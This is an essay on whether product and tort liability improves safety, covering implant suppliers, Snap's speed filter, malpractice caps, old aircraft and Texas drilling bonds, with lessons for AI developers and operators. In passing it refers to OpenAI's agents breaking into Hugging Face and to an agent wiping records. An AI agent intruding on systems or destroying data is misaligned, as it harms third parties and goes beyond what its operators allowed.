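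Liability is also expensive. Polinsky and Shavell's *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* reports that the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal costs for every dollar that reaches a victim. It also cites an estimate by Manning that lawsuits raised the price of the vaccine enough to leave more than a million children unvaccinated.

In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, the law professors Goldberg and Zipursky reply that Polinsky and Shavell demand strong evidence that liability works, but much less evidence that pressure from customers and regulators does. Customers may take years to learn of a danger, and defective Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths before their recall. Regulators have small budgets and depend on the companies for information. Lawsuits can alert customers and regulators to dangers, so pressure from both might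 weaken if the lawsuits stopped.

They also point to interviews that Polinsky and Shavell left out. In 1983 George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed executives of large companies and found that product liability influenced design decisions more than regulation or reputation did, although it often gave the executives no clear idea of what to change. Polinsky and Shavell answer that they excluded such surveys because surveys do not measure accidents. They add that two business surveys from 1986 and 1987 gave markedly different pictures of how companies responded to liability.

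Both sides cite Graham's study as support. Goldberg and Zipursky quote his conclusion that liability contributed to most of the improvements he examined and sometimes made them happen sooner. Polinsky and Shavell object that this omits his statistical result and his finding that liability was never necessary. The two readings are compatible, because if lawsuits bring a safer fuel tank forward by three years, they were not necessary for the change but still save the people who would have burned to death in that time.

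### From "no effect found" to "no effect"

A study can miss a real effect if it counts too many accidents that liability could not have prevented. Suppose 100,000 people a year have accidents at home, and defective products cause 5% of these. If liability prevented a fifth of the accidents caused by defects, it would spare 1,000 people, but the total would fall by only 1%. Ordinary yearly variation could easily hide that drop. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge this weakness in Priest's study, which covered general categories of accident. Graham's data had a similar problem, since most road deaths have nothing to do with defects. He wrote only that any benefit was too small and subtle to detect.

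His measure of liability was also crude. Goldberg and Zipursky note that it came from a count of reported court cases in a legal database. Errors in such a measure tend to make a real effect look smaller. Timing also makes the vaccine evidence hard to interpret, because most of the lawsuits came in the last years of the data, and a safer vaccine would have needed years of development and official approval before use.

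The deeper objection is that no study in the debate observed a market without any liability. Before the 1960s, injured customers could already sue for negligence or a broken warranty, so the studies test whether stricter and more frequent liability improved on the older kind. Goldberg and Zipursky consider this the most serious flaw in the argument.

Polinsky and Shavell reply with an example about soft drink bottles. A court may recognise some precautions against exploding bottles but not know that how fast the glass cools affects whether it cracks. Under negligence, the manufacturer would take only the precautions the court recognises. Under a rule that makes it pay for every defective bottle, it would control the cooling as well. If companies respond to negligence suits, they should respond to the stricter rule too, and accidents should fall further. The studies found no such fall, so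 Polinsky and Shavell doubt that the negligence suits had much effect either.

The argument works only if the stricter rule made additional precautions worthwhile for companies. When the court set the negligence standard correctly, the company with the record-wiping agent bought the same monitoring under both rules. A study comparing the company's care before and after the rule changed would find no difference, even though each rule had cut the risk by more than half. Design cases also turned out to resemble negligence cases, so the legal change was smaller than it looked.

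Still, manufacturers' legal bills grew enormously, which should have led any company neglecting cheap precautions to take them. The studies are moderate evidence that extra lawsuits add little to product safety where customers are well informed, regulators are active and some liability already exists. Polinsky and Shavell claim only that the benefit is often small, and they deny having said that it is zero.

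Those conditions hold only partly for AI. The United States has no approval process for AI models like the one it has for drugs, and Polinsky and Shavell agree that liability would undoubtedly do more for safety if regulation did not exist. Like Weil, they think the case for liability is stronger when the victims are not the company's customers, such as fishermen after an oil spill. Hugging Face was in that position when OpenAI's agents broke in. A ChatGPT user who gets bad advice is closer to an ordinary customer, and Polinsky and Shavell are sceptical of liability for harm to customers.

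### The suppliers who stopped selling

Accident rates also cannot show what companies changed. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have studied this more directly by counting patents and new products. Their 2019 paper, *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, examines a wave of lawsuits over medical implants in the early 1990s.

Vitek led the American market for implants that replace the jaw joint. Surgeons liked its product until the implants began to break up and damage the surrounding bone. After Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, patients filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of plastic for each implant. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation lasted ten years and cost it more than $40 million, or about $61,000 per lawsuit.

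For decades, DuPont had tried to protect itself by telling implant makers that its materials were not designed for medical use and that the makers must rely on their own medical judgment. Common law also gave suppliers of raw materials some protection. DuPont was still sued, and in a letter of 15 January 1993 it told its customers that it would stop supplying materials for permanent implants by the end of January 1994. It blamed the "unpredictable and excessive costs of doing business" with implant manufacturers. Makers of temporary implants could still buy materials, but only under a contract that named the intended use and included terms to manage DuPont's risk.

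Other suppliers had also watched the litigation, and in 1992 Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying makers of permanent implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly for fear of lawsuits. Many of those that stayed wanted the customer to cover their legal losses and prove it could afford to.

Galasso and Luo explain the exits with a simple model. Suppose a material costs nothing to make, and the most that each potential buyer would pay for a unit is spread evenly between zero and $1. The supplier earns the most by charging 50 cents, which half the buyers will pay. If each unit then brings an expected 50 cents of legal costs, the most profitable price rises to 75 cents, which only a quarter will pay. Once the expected legal cost reaches $1, no buyer would pay more than that, so the supplier leaves. It loses little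 by leaving if, like DuPont, it earns nearly all its money elsewhere.

### How the comparison works

Galasso and Luo used a method called difference-in-differences to separate the effect of the lawsuits from other changes in medicine and the economy, which could also have reduced patenting after 1990. The method measures how much an outcome changed in the group that an event affected, then subtracts the change over the same period in a similar group that the event did not affect. The difference is the estimated effect of the event.

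They sorted American medical device patents from 1985 to 1995 into 2,696 narrow technical categories. They treated categories in which at least 80% of the patents concerned implants as affected, and compared them with the rest. They left out jaw and breast implants because the failures themselves might have discouraged inventors.

| | Patents per category each year |
|---|---|
| Other medical devices, from 1990 | 2.06 |
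| Gap between the two groups before 1990 | 0.52 |
| Implants from 1990, if the gap had not changed | 1.54 |
| Implants from 1990, actual | 0.98 |
| Estimated effect of the lawsuits | −0.56, or 36% |

The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the lawsuits. This can't be tested directly, but the gap between the groups showed no clear trend before 1990. It began to widen in 1990, and by 1995 the shortfall was about four times as large, which fits a gradual loss of suppliers.

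The lawsuits could also have affected the comparison group. If inventors moved from implants to other devices, patenting in those other categories would rise and exaggerate the effect. When Galasso and Luo removed every company that patented in both groups, the estimate fell from 0.56 to 0.46, so such moves could explain at most about a sixth of the effect.

The decline might also have happened because patients became afraid of implants or implant makers feared lawsuits. To separate these explanations from the loss of suppliers, Galasso and Luo compared American companies with foreign ones. Both sold to American patients and faced American courts, but the foreign companies could more easily buy materials abroad. Implant patents fell much further at the American companies. Hospital records also showed no drop in implant operations. Together, these findings are strong evidence that the loss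 of suppliers caused much of the decline.

### What the withdrawal achieved

Patenting of the polymers used in implants did not fall, even at DuPont. Implants were such a small part of the suppliers' business that leaving that market gave them no reason to do less research. The journal version, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022), reaches the same conclusion about both implants and polymers.

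DuPont had in effect ruled out one use of a general-purpose material, whether or not a particular implant was dangerous. Makers of heart valves with a good record lost their supplier along with makers of faulty jaw joints. Galasso and Luo found that patents declined at companies of all sizes and at every level of quality, measured by how often later patents cited them. The decline was larger in the most-cited fifth than in the middle fifth.

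In 1998, Congress passed a law that protects suppliers from implant lawsuits if they take no part in designing or making the implant and their material is not itself defective. Within four or five years, implant patenting returned to its earlier level relative to other devices. It never rose above that level to make up for the lost years, which suggests that many of the missing inventions were never made, rather than delayed. The recovery is weaker evidence of liability's effect than the decline, because device makers were also finding new materials and offering suppliers better contracts.

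Galasso and Luo put the value of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but they warn that the calculation is only illustrative. It also does not fully count the injuries that patients avoided because some bad implants never reached them. Nobody knows how large that benefit was, so the study shows that liability reduced innovation but not whether patients were worse off.

Galasso and Luo expect something similar in AI and robotics, where large companies supply general-purpose technology to many small ones that could not pay for a serious accident. A model developer that earned little from medical start-ups might forbid medical uses and keep improving its model. Unlike DuPont, which could not watch what happened to its polymer inside a patient, a developer that runs its model on its own servers can monitor requests and block only the dangerous ones. A developer that publishes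 its model's weights has much less control, so its position is closer to DuPont's.

### When the maker itself is sued

DuPont faced lawsuits over another company's product, while *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) studies lawsuits against device makers themselves. Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020 and counted their applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, to sell new devices. Sixteen of the firms faced mass litigation, totalling about 215,000 individual cases.

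During the litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, a defendant was roughly 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device in the category the lawsuits concerned. Other companies in that category also introduced fewer products, but the drop was smaller. Neither group introduced fewer products in other categories, even closely related ones. Product introductions recovered soon after the cases ended, and the firms never reduced their patenting.

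The continued patenting suggests that the companies kept inventing but waited to sell the results. They had legal reasons to wait. If a company redesigns a device during a lawsuit, the plaintiffs may present the new design as proof that the old one was defective. By waiting, the company may also learn from the case what courts and regulators will expect of the next model. Liability can thus delay the improvements it is meant to encourage, and patients may continue to receive the old device.

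A faulty device could lead both to lawsuits and to a pause in new products, even if the lawsuits themselves had no effect. Galasso and Luo used American reporting rules to address this problem. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA let some manufacturers report device problems through a system closed to the public. Lawyers could not see these reports, so a company that used the system was less likely to be sued over a given number of failures. Galasso and Luo isolated the differences in litigation that came from public access to the reports, and again found that more litigation meant fewer new products. This check is imperfect, since doctors could read the public reports too and might have become warier of new devices in those categories.

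The other feature was a 2008 Supreme Court ruling, *Riegel v. Medtronic*, which gave devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review much more protection from state-law suits. Litigation over those devices dropped, and comparing them with other devices supported the same conclusion. Doctors' access to reports cannot easily explain that result.

Devices that companies introduced during or after litigation appear to have been safer than earlier ones. FDA reports of problems with these devices were less likely to involve an injury or a death, and the companies filed more safety-related patents. However, publicity about a lawsuit may lead people to report minor problems that they would once have ignored, which would make the average reported problem look less serious. Patent filings avoid this bias, but they do not show that patients were safer. Neither measure distinguishes a better-built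 version of the same device from a device that does less.

This is more encouraging for supporters of liability than what happened with the implant suppliers. The device makers made their money from the products that caused the lawsuits, so they had good reason to fix them. DuPont, one of those suppliers, earned almost nothing from jaw implants and had no control over their design.

### How much liability is too much

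Liability can increase research as well as reduce it, because a company facing lawsuits has more to gain from inventing a safer product. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared what large American manufacturers paid for liability insurance in the 1980s with how much research they did. Higher liability costs went together with more product research when those costs were low to moderate, but with less when they were very high. For the average company in the data, liability costs raised research spending relative to sales by an estimated 15%.

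Viscusi and Moore compared different companies rather than the same company before and after a change in the law. A maker of complicated machines may pay more for insurance and do more research simply because its products are complicated. An AI company also cannot use the turning point they found in the 1980s data to work out how much liability would be too much.

The reason a turning point exists carries over more easily. A company will pay for research into a safer product if it expects the product to remain profitable. When expected liability exceeds everything the product can earn, leaving the market is cheaper. DuPont reached that point with jaw implants, which had brought in a few thousand dollars, although $40 million was a small sum for the company as a whole. Whether liability will drive a company out of a market therefore depends less on the company's size than on what the product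 earns and how much research could improve its safety.

Holding a product's users liable can also encourage its makers to innovate. In an earlier study (2017), Galasso and Luo found that medical device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' liability for malpractice. This fits Hay and Spier's theory about liable customers. It also suggests that making hospitals or law firms liable for mistakes with AI could increase demand for safer AI, even if developers faced no lawsuits.

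### The speed filter

Snapchat's speed filter, which displayed how fast a phone was moving, is a clear case of a company removing a software function after litigation. A driver in Georgia hit another car at high speed in 2015, and the injured man sued both her and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, in 2016. In May 2017, three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at more than 110 miles an hour. One of them had opened the filter shortly before the crash. The parents of two of the men sued Snap in 2019.

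Snap first warned users not to use the app while driving, made the feature less prominent and capped the speed it would display at 35 miles an hour. A trial court dismissed the Wisconsin case in 2020 under a federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. An appeals court revived the case in May 2021 because the parents were challenging Snap's own design. In June, Snap announced that it would remove the feature.

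Snap told the American broadcaster NPR that hardly anyone used the feature any more, and did not say the lawsuits were the reason for removing it. The timing suggests that the ruling mattered, since Snap had defended the feature for years and then removed it within about six weeks of the ruling. But campaigners and journalists had also criticised the feature, and there is no comparison group to show what Snap would have done without the lawsuits. If Snap's explanation is true, it also had little to lose by removing the feature.

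At that point, no court had ordered Snap to pay damages, and the parents had won only the right to continue their case. As with DuPont, the prospect of more litigation may have been enough to make Snap act.

### Which responses limited the product

| Company | What it did | Kind of response | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Redesigned the Pinto's fuel tank | Safer design | Publicity and federal regulators |
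| Makers of the childhood vaccine | Kept the vaccine the same and charged more | None of the four | Any redesign needed official approval |
| DuPont, before 1993 | Told implant makers to rely on their own medical judgment | Warning | Almost no revenue at stake |
| DuPont, from 1993 | Stopped supplying permanent implants | Withdrawal | Almost no revenue at stake |
| DuPont, from 1993 | Supplied temporary implants only under special contracts | Narrower function, by limiting permitted uses | Almost no revenue at stake |
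| Medical device makers | Delayed new devices, then introduced safer ones | Temporary withdrawal of new products, then safer design | FDA rules and demand for safety |
| Snap, before 2021 | Told users not to use the app while driving | Warning | Public criticism |
| Snap, by 2021 | Capped the speed display, then removed it | Narrower function | Public criticism and little remaining use |

DuPont and Snap, the two companies that closed off a use or removed a function, gave up very little revenue. Both had tried warnings first. Ford and the device makers were sued over products they depended on, and they redesigned those products. These are only a few cases, and researchers tend to study the dramatic ones, but they fit the theory that a company will accept a limit when it costs less than the alternatives. An AI developer under similar pressure would probably give up marginal functions fairly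 readily, but look for almost any other solution before restricting the abilities its customers pay for.

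## What liability did to doctors, pilots and oil drillers

Most businesses that use AI resemble hospitals and pilots more than they resemble Ford, because they work with equipment that someone else designed and decide when to use it, for what, and how carefully. Legislatures have changed the liability of several groups like this, often in only some states or for only some aircraft, and researchers have compared the results.

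In *Reality in the Economic Analysis of Tort Law* (1994), the legal scholar Gary Schwartz reviewed the early evidence on whether liability deters. He accepted a moderate version of the claim, that liability prevents a meaningful number of accidents but considerably fewer than economic models predict. He rejected the strong version, that people respond as thoroughly as the models predict.

### Doctors and capped damages

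A doctor has little money at stake in a malpractice suit. Nora Freeman Engstrom, writing for Jotwell, notes that only about 2% of patients injured by negligence ever sue, and that one in six valid claims brings no payment. The expected damages for a $1 million injury are therefore about $17,000, even if every patient who is paid recovers the full loss. The doctor's insurer pays that and rarely charges careless doctors more than careful ones. For the doctor, the main harms of a lawsuit are lost time, stress and damage to their reputation.

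Medical negligence is common enough for better incentives to matter. Schwartz describes a Harvard study of the records of 31,000 patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984. About four in every 100 were injured by their treatment, and in one of those four cases the doctor or hospital was negligent.

Many American states have capped the damages that patients can receive for pain and suffering, which make up more than half of a typical malpractice award. If liability makes doctors careful, injuries should rise after a state adopts a cap. Zabinski and Black (2022) tested this in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, using the difference-in-differences method to compare the five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) with states that had no caps in those years. They measured safety with indicators, developed by a federal health research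 agency, that use hospital billing records to count injuries that are often preventable.

Engstrom reviewed an earlier version of the study, which had 26 comparison states. In that version, preventable injuries rose by 10% to 15% in the states with caps. If 20 patients in every 1,000 had suffered such an injury before the caps, 22 or 23 would have afterwards. The increase built up gradually and was similar across the indicators and the five states, but deaths did not rise.

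Billing records miss many injuries, as Zabinski and Black acknowledge, and something other than the caps may have changed in the five states. Engstrom mentions that many experts think the fear of lawsuits leads doctors to hide mistakes. If caps made hospitals more candid, recorded injuries would rise even if doctors were as careful as before.

Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found that caps on damages had no significant effect on any of their measures of quality. These included deaths in hospital from selected conditions, hospital stays that good outpatient care would have prevented, and injuries to mothers during childbirth. The data came from hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and surveys about cancer screening up to 2008. The estimates were precise enough to rule out a large effect. At one end of the margin of error, leaving damages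 uncapped reduced hospital deaths by only 2%.

The two studies differ partly because of their dates. Frakes and Jena mostly studied caps that states adopted in the 1980s, and the hospital records they used end in 2005, when the newest caps had barely taken effect. If the harm from a cap builds up gradually, those records would have missed most of the increase that Zabinski and Black found. The studies also counted different things. Zabinski and Black found more non-fatal injuries across many kinds of hospital treatment, while Frakes and Jena counted such injuries only in childbirth. Still, if caps made doctors less careful in the 2000s, the caps of the 1980s should have had some similar effect.

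Most other research has found no effect either. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies, some of which covered more than one outcome.

| Outcome | Studies that found no link with liability | Studies that found some evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Results of childbirth | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside childbirth | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable hospital stays | 7 | 0 |
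| Other measures, such as safety indicators and patient satisfaction | 7 | 5 |

An editorial in the same issue of the journal, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), warned that the review may have understated the effect of liability because it combined studies of subtle legal reforms with studies of insurance premiums and numbers of claims. The editorial also pointed out that doctors know little about malpractice law and hardly react to real differences in their risk of liability. Doctors who don't know that their state has adopted a cap on damages have no reason to change how they practice in response.

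The most recent review is *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), which the Kentucky Hospital Association funded. It covers more than 100 pieces of evidence and concludes that caps on pain-and-suffering awards generally do not make patients worse off. Some of this research, like the studies of manufacturers, may have missed a real effect, as Courtemanche and Garuccio admit. They list Zabinski and Black's result as an exception, along with a 2012 study that found more deaths from medical and surgical complications after caps. The evidence as a whole suggests that caps have little effect on total deaths but may lead to more of the lesser injuries.

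A cap reduces damages but leaves the rest of malpractice law in place, so these studies cannot show what doctors would do with no liability. The American military comes closer to that situation, because active-duty patients cannot sue over treatment on a military base. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, two studies of this immunity found that it led to fewer diagnostic procedures and less spending on hospital care, with no detectable effect on the health of mothers and babies. The threat of lawsuits thus changed what doctors did, but at least in childbirth it did not make patients measurably safer.

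### Telling doctors what to do

Frakes and Jena think caps on damages have little effect because courts mostly judge doctors by what other doctors usually do. Suppose a test would help certain patients, and doctors in one town give it to 60% of them while doctors elsewhere give it to 80%. If the court compares a doctor with colleagues in the same town, a doctor who follows local habits is not negligent, so larger damages give nobody there a reason to test more. Under a national standard, doctors who follow those habits fall short.

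About 14 states switched from local to national standards of care during the period Frakes and Jena studied. Where care had been worse than the national average, it improved substantially after the switch. Where it had been better, it did not get worse, although the legal standard was now lower. Frakes and Jena report the same pattern more cautiously in the published version (2016). A drift towards the average does not explain the pattern well, because care in the better states should then have got worse. But doctors may have improved because the new rule taught them what good practice was, rather than because they feared having to pay.

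Schwartz collected other cases in which doctors responded to a specific duty. Patients almost always win their lawsuits when a surgeon leaves an instrument inside them, and by 1994 about a quarter of hospitals had installed computer systems to keep track of instruments. In Canada, a leading court ruling required doctors to tell patients more about the risks of treatment. Two years later, only 26% of surgeons had heard of the ruling, but almost 60% of those who had heard of it had changed their practice.

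Liability had its clearest success in anaesthesia. Injuries from anaesthesia frequently led to lawsuits, and in the mid-1980s doctors at Harvard's hospitals wrote detailed rules for monitoring patients, largely because of the threat of liability. Accidents fell sharply. The national society of anaesthesiologists then published its own guidelines, and many insurers reduced their premiums. Liability led the profession to work out what proper care required, and other hospitals could then copy the rules.

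An AI operator today has less guidance than those surgeons had, because courts have said little about how closely a business must supervise an AI agent. The medical evidence suggests that a clear rule, such as requiring a person to approve every payment above a certain amount, would change operators' behaviour more than larger damages for breaking a vague one.

Doctors have rarely responded to liability by limiting what they do. In the Harvard survey of New York doctors, almost 78% said the threat of liability had led them to spend more time explaining risks to patients, which serves the same purpose as a warning label. Others ordered more tests, saw patients more often or kept better records. Some rural general practitioners did stop delivering babies, so their patients had to travel to distant cities. Schwartz thinks this may have been an improvement, because the patients ended up with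 specialists. AI operators may be less willing than doctors to add checks, because doctors often earn money from an extra test while an operator has to pay for an extra check.

### Pilots who could no longer sue

Thousands of small planes built in the 1930s and 1940s were still flying in the 2000s, and their manufacturers could once face lawsuits over any of them. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which bars lawsuits against manufacturers over defects in planes more than 18 years old. It covers aircraft with fewer than 20 seats outside the airlines and the armed forces. The act ended manufacturers' liability for about two-thirds of these planes at once, and for others as they aged.

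Normally, a change like this gives owners more reason to be careful, because they can no longer recover their losses, but gives manufacturers less reason to build safe planes. Accident statistics mix the two effects. In this case, the manufacturers had designed and sold the planes decades earlier and could do little to change them. This let economists isolate the effect on owners and pilots, as Alexander Tabarrok, one of those who studied the law, explained in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013).

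Suppose a crash costs an owner $100,000, and before the law the manufacturer would have paid $40,000 of that on average. A plane has about a 0.74% chance of an accident in a given year. A precaution that prevents a tenth of accidents is then worth $44 a year to an owner who can sue the manufacturer, and $74 to one who cannot. If the precaution costs $60 a year, only the owner who cannot sue will take it. People take less care when someone else bears part of the loss, which economists call moral hazard.

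Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, estimated that the end of manufacturers' liability made accidents about 13.6% less likely. An earlier version, Helland and Tabarrok (2008), put the reduction at 11.2% and describes the tests in detail. Helland and Tabarrok followed a sample of 20,000 planes from 1982 to 2003 and controlled for each plane's age, model and use, and for changes that affected all planes in a given year.

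Helland and Tabarrok tested whether the improvement had other causes, such as owners always becoming more careful when a plane turns 18, or old planes in general becoming safer in the 1990s. They looked for an effect in the years before 1994, as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, and found none. They also studied only the planes that turned 18 after the law was in force, each losing its cover in a different year, and found a reduction of 11.6%. Comparing planes aged 17 with planes aged 19 suggested a drop of about 15%, but that estimate was so imprecise that it could be due to chance. The agreement between the first two methods makes it likely that the law caused the improvement.

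Owners seem to have reduced accidents mostly by flying less and avoiding dangerous conditions. The share of planes in active use fell by about 5%. Night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by about two-thirds, although it had made up only 13% of flying hours. These figures are less reliable than the accident estimates because they come from a survey that covered models rather than individual planes, and the data ended in 1996.

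Helland and Tabarrok also studied whether pilots took more precautions, but they had records of precautions only for planes that had been in accidents. Those planes are not typical, since owners who skip inspections probably have more accidents. To reduce this problem, they looked at accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, because a sudden storm can catch a careful pilot as easily as a careless one. In these accidents, crews of planes that manufacturers were not liable for became more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. They were also 14.5% more likely to have had the plane inspected within the past year.

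Nearly all of the reduction was in minor accidents, according to the 2008 paper. That makes sense, because pilots already avoid fatal crashes to save their own lives, and money is more likely to affect how careful they are about a damaged wing. Helland and Tabarrok give this result little weight, since it would mean that minor accidents had almost disappeared. But if it is even roughly right, their estimate that the law would have saved 58 lives in a year like 1993 is too high, because it assumes that fatal accidents fell as much as minor ones.

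The owners who stopped flying at night did something close to what supporters of AI liability want operators to do. They left their aircraft unchanged but ruled out one of the more dangerous uses. A business could similarly keep an AI agent but not let it delete files or work overnight without supervision.

But pilots differ from most AI operators because they are often the victims of their own accidents. The 1994 law left them to bear their own losses, and that was enough to make them careful, even though it did not increase what they owed strangers. Freeing an AI developer from liability gives a business no new reason to prevent its agent from wiping a stranger's records, unless the law makes the business pay instead. Helland and Tabarrok add that aviation is heavily regulated and that pilots have plenty of information about safety. A small firm with a new AI agent may not know which of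 the agent's functions are dangerous.

The study also cannot show how liability affects the design of new products, because the law left manufacturers liable for the first 18 years of every new plane, and the planes it did affect were already built. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can change the model at any time, so relieving it of liability could make the model more dangerous. A study of old aircraft could not detect that effect.

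The aviation magazine AVweb's *GARA* reports that the law shifted much of manufacturers' liability to other aviation businesses, and that a federal appeals court let manufacturers face new claims after they revised an old plane's flight manual. Helland and Tabarrok thought injured owners were unlikely to recover damages from anyone else. If some could, ending their claims completely might have reduced accidents even more.

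Pilots' associations had lobbied hard for the law, even though it took away their own members' right to sue over old planes. The pilots evidently cared more about being able to buy new ones. Cessna and Beech had stopped making small planes because of liability, much as DuPont stopped supplying implant makers, and both planemakers resumed production soon after the law passed.

### Drillers who had to show they could pay

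Small oil companies in Texas could avoid paying for a polluted site or an unplugged well by going bankrupt, so liability did not fully deter them. A 2001 law largely closed this loophole by requiring every driller to obtain a bond, a form of insurance that covers the clean-up if the driller fails to pay. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers set the price of the bond according to the driller's safety record and ability to pay. A careless company therefore had to pay for its risk before anything went wrong.

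Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the rule's effects by using its staggered introduction in Texas. Each company had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003, and the state regulator had assigned the renewal months long before. For a year, Boomhower could therefore compare companies that already had a bond with similar companies that did not yet need one.

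About 10% of companies left the business in a normal year, and the rule raised that share by 5 to 7 percentage points. The online appendix to Boomhower's paper shows how much the effect depended on company size. The smallest fifth of companies earned less than $27,000 a year from oil and gas, and the largest fifth earned more than about $1 million.

| Size of company | Left in the year before the rule | Left in the year of the rule | Left in the year after |
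|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Small companies that had to comply also produced about 5% less oil and gas. Boomhower found no similar drop when companies renewed their licences in the years before and after.

Much of the drilling continued under new owners. Among the smallest 60% of companies, 15.6% of leases (sites where a company has the right to drill) changed hands in the year of the rule, compared with 9.0% in nearby years. For their best leases, the share rose from 3.9% to 12.8%. Most of the production went to larger companies with better environmental records. Some expensive production stopped, and Boomhower suggests that it may have been doing more harm than good.

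Companies leaving the industry abandoned about 16 wells a month in total before the rule and about 3 a month after it. Abandoned wells per lease fell by 65% overall and by 76% among the smallest four-fifths of companies. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter overall and by a third among the smaller companies. The largest companies, which could already pay for the damage they caused, did not noticeably change their behaviour. The theory of insolvency predicts this pattern, which makes other explanations, such as a general improvement in drilling technology, less likely.

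Blowouts, which are uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69% per active rig, but this is the least certain of the results. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual companies, so the figure covers the whole state, including the large companies whose behaviour did not otherwise change. A comparison with Louisiana, which had no such rule, reduced the estimate to 51%, with a margin of error that runs from a very small drop to an almost complete one.

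Companies that stayed in business did not necessarily become much safer. The drillers with the worst environmental records left, which would have reduced the rate of violations even if the others had changed nothing. It hardly matters to the public whether a bad driller improves or leaves. But a similar rule for AI operators might mean that fewer small businesses use AI agents, while those that still do give their agents as much freedom as before. Some careful companies would probably leave too, because a small company with no safety record can find a bond expensive however safe it is.

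The rule has also become less effective. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that a company with 100 or more wells has to post a bond of only $250,000, although plugging and cleaning up a typical abandoned well costs $20,000 to $40,000. At $30,000 a well, the bond would cover a twelfth of the $3 million bill that a company with 100 wells could leave behind, and less than 1% of the bill for a company with 1,000 wells.

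Companies can also sell their old wells to buyers who are less able to pay. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, found that American wells with low revenues are especially likely to pass to companies with low revenues. The new owners produce about as much from the wells but are less likely to plug them. In April 2026 Texas had more than 12,000 orphaned wells (abandoned wells with no known or solvent owner), 37% more than a year earlier, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas’s orphaned well count continues to grow, contaminating land and water* (2026). This does not contradict Boomhower's results, which cover the first few years of the rule, but it suggests that the financial strength companies are required to show has to keep up with the possible damage, and that the requirement has to apply to anyone who buys the risky asset. An AI company could likewise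 move its riskiest agents into a subsidiary with few assets.

### Drivers and employers

Drivers are closer to ordinary AI users, since most are individuals who know little law. In the 1970s, many American states adopted no-fault insurance. Under this system, a driver's own insurer pays for smaller injuries regardless of who caused the accident, and only victims with more serious injuries can sue. If liability makes people drive carefully, road deaths should have risen in those states.

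The evidence Schwartz reviewed is contradictory. One 1980 study found that strong no-fault laws raised road deaths by more than 10%, but critics attacked its methods, and four studies between 1985 and 1992 found no increase. A 1994 study found that a no-fault law barring a quarter of injury claims raised deaths by 18%. In 2015, Engstrom reported that studies of American states, using increasingly sophisticated statistics, had found no effect, but she considered the question open.

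Quebec went further and abolished all lawsuits over road injuries. Fatal accidents rose by an estimated 7% in one study and about 10% in another. However, the province also stopped charging higher premiums to risky groups such as teenagers, and according to the study with the lower estimate, this mattered more than the end of lawsuits. When teenagers' insurance became very expensive in California, their share of the state's drivers fell from 7% in 1980 to 5% in 1990, and their share of injury accidents fell from almost 17% to 12%. Liability may thus reduce accidents by making driving expensive for the riskiest people, even if it does not make anyone drive better.

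Under workers' compensation, employers pay for injuries at work whether or not anyone proves negligence, but the payments are limited. From the 1910s, most American states replaced negligence suits with this system. Schwartz cites one study that found fewer deaths at work after the switch, and another, mostly of coal mines, that found more accidents. Both systems make employers pay, so these studies do not test whether liability itself makes work safer.

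The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi came closer to testing that. They compared deaths at work before and after states raised the level of compensation, and estimated that workers' compensation reduces deaths by about a third compared with no employer liability at all. The exact figure is uncertain, because no state in their data had abolished employers' liability and they had to extrapolate, but a large effect is plausible. Injured workers know who their employer is and do not have to prove fault, so employers pay for a much larger share of injuries than doctors do. Employers also control the workplace, and many can afford safer equipment.

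Schwartz found this kind of response when he interviewed the risk managers of two large American railroads. Railroad workers can sue their employers under a federal negligence law. After many began claiming for hearing loss, the railroads introduced measures to protect workers' hearing but kept running noisy trains.

### The results side by side

| Who bore the loss | What they controlled | What changed | By how much |
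|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors and hospitals, after five states capped damages | How carefully they treated patients | Non-fatal injuries rose, but deaths did not | 10% to 15% in the early version of the study |
| Doctors, after earlier caps in many states | The same | No significant change in quality | Any effect on hospital deaths was about 2% at most |
| Doctors, after a switch to national standards of care | Which tests and treatments they provided | Care improved where it had been poor | Substantial there, with no decline elsewhere |
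| Owners and pilots of old planes, after manufacturers stopped being liable | When, how often and how carefully they flew | Fewer accidents and less night flying | Accidents down about 13.6% |
| Small oil drillers, after Texas required bonds | How they ran their wells, and whether they stayed in business | More companies left, output fell and pollution decreased | Output down 5%, water violations down a third, abandoned wells per lease down 76% |
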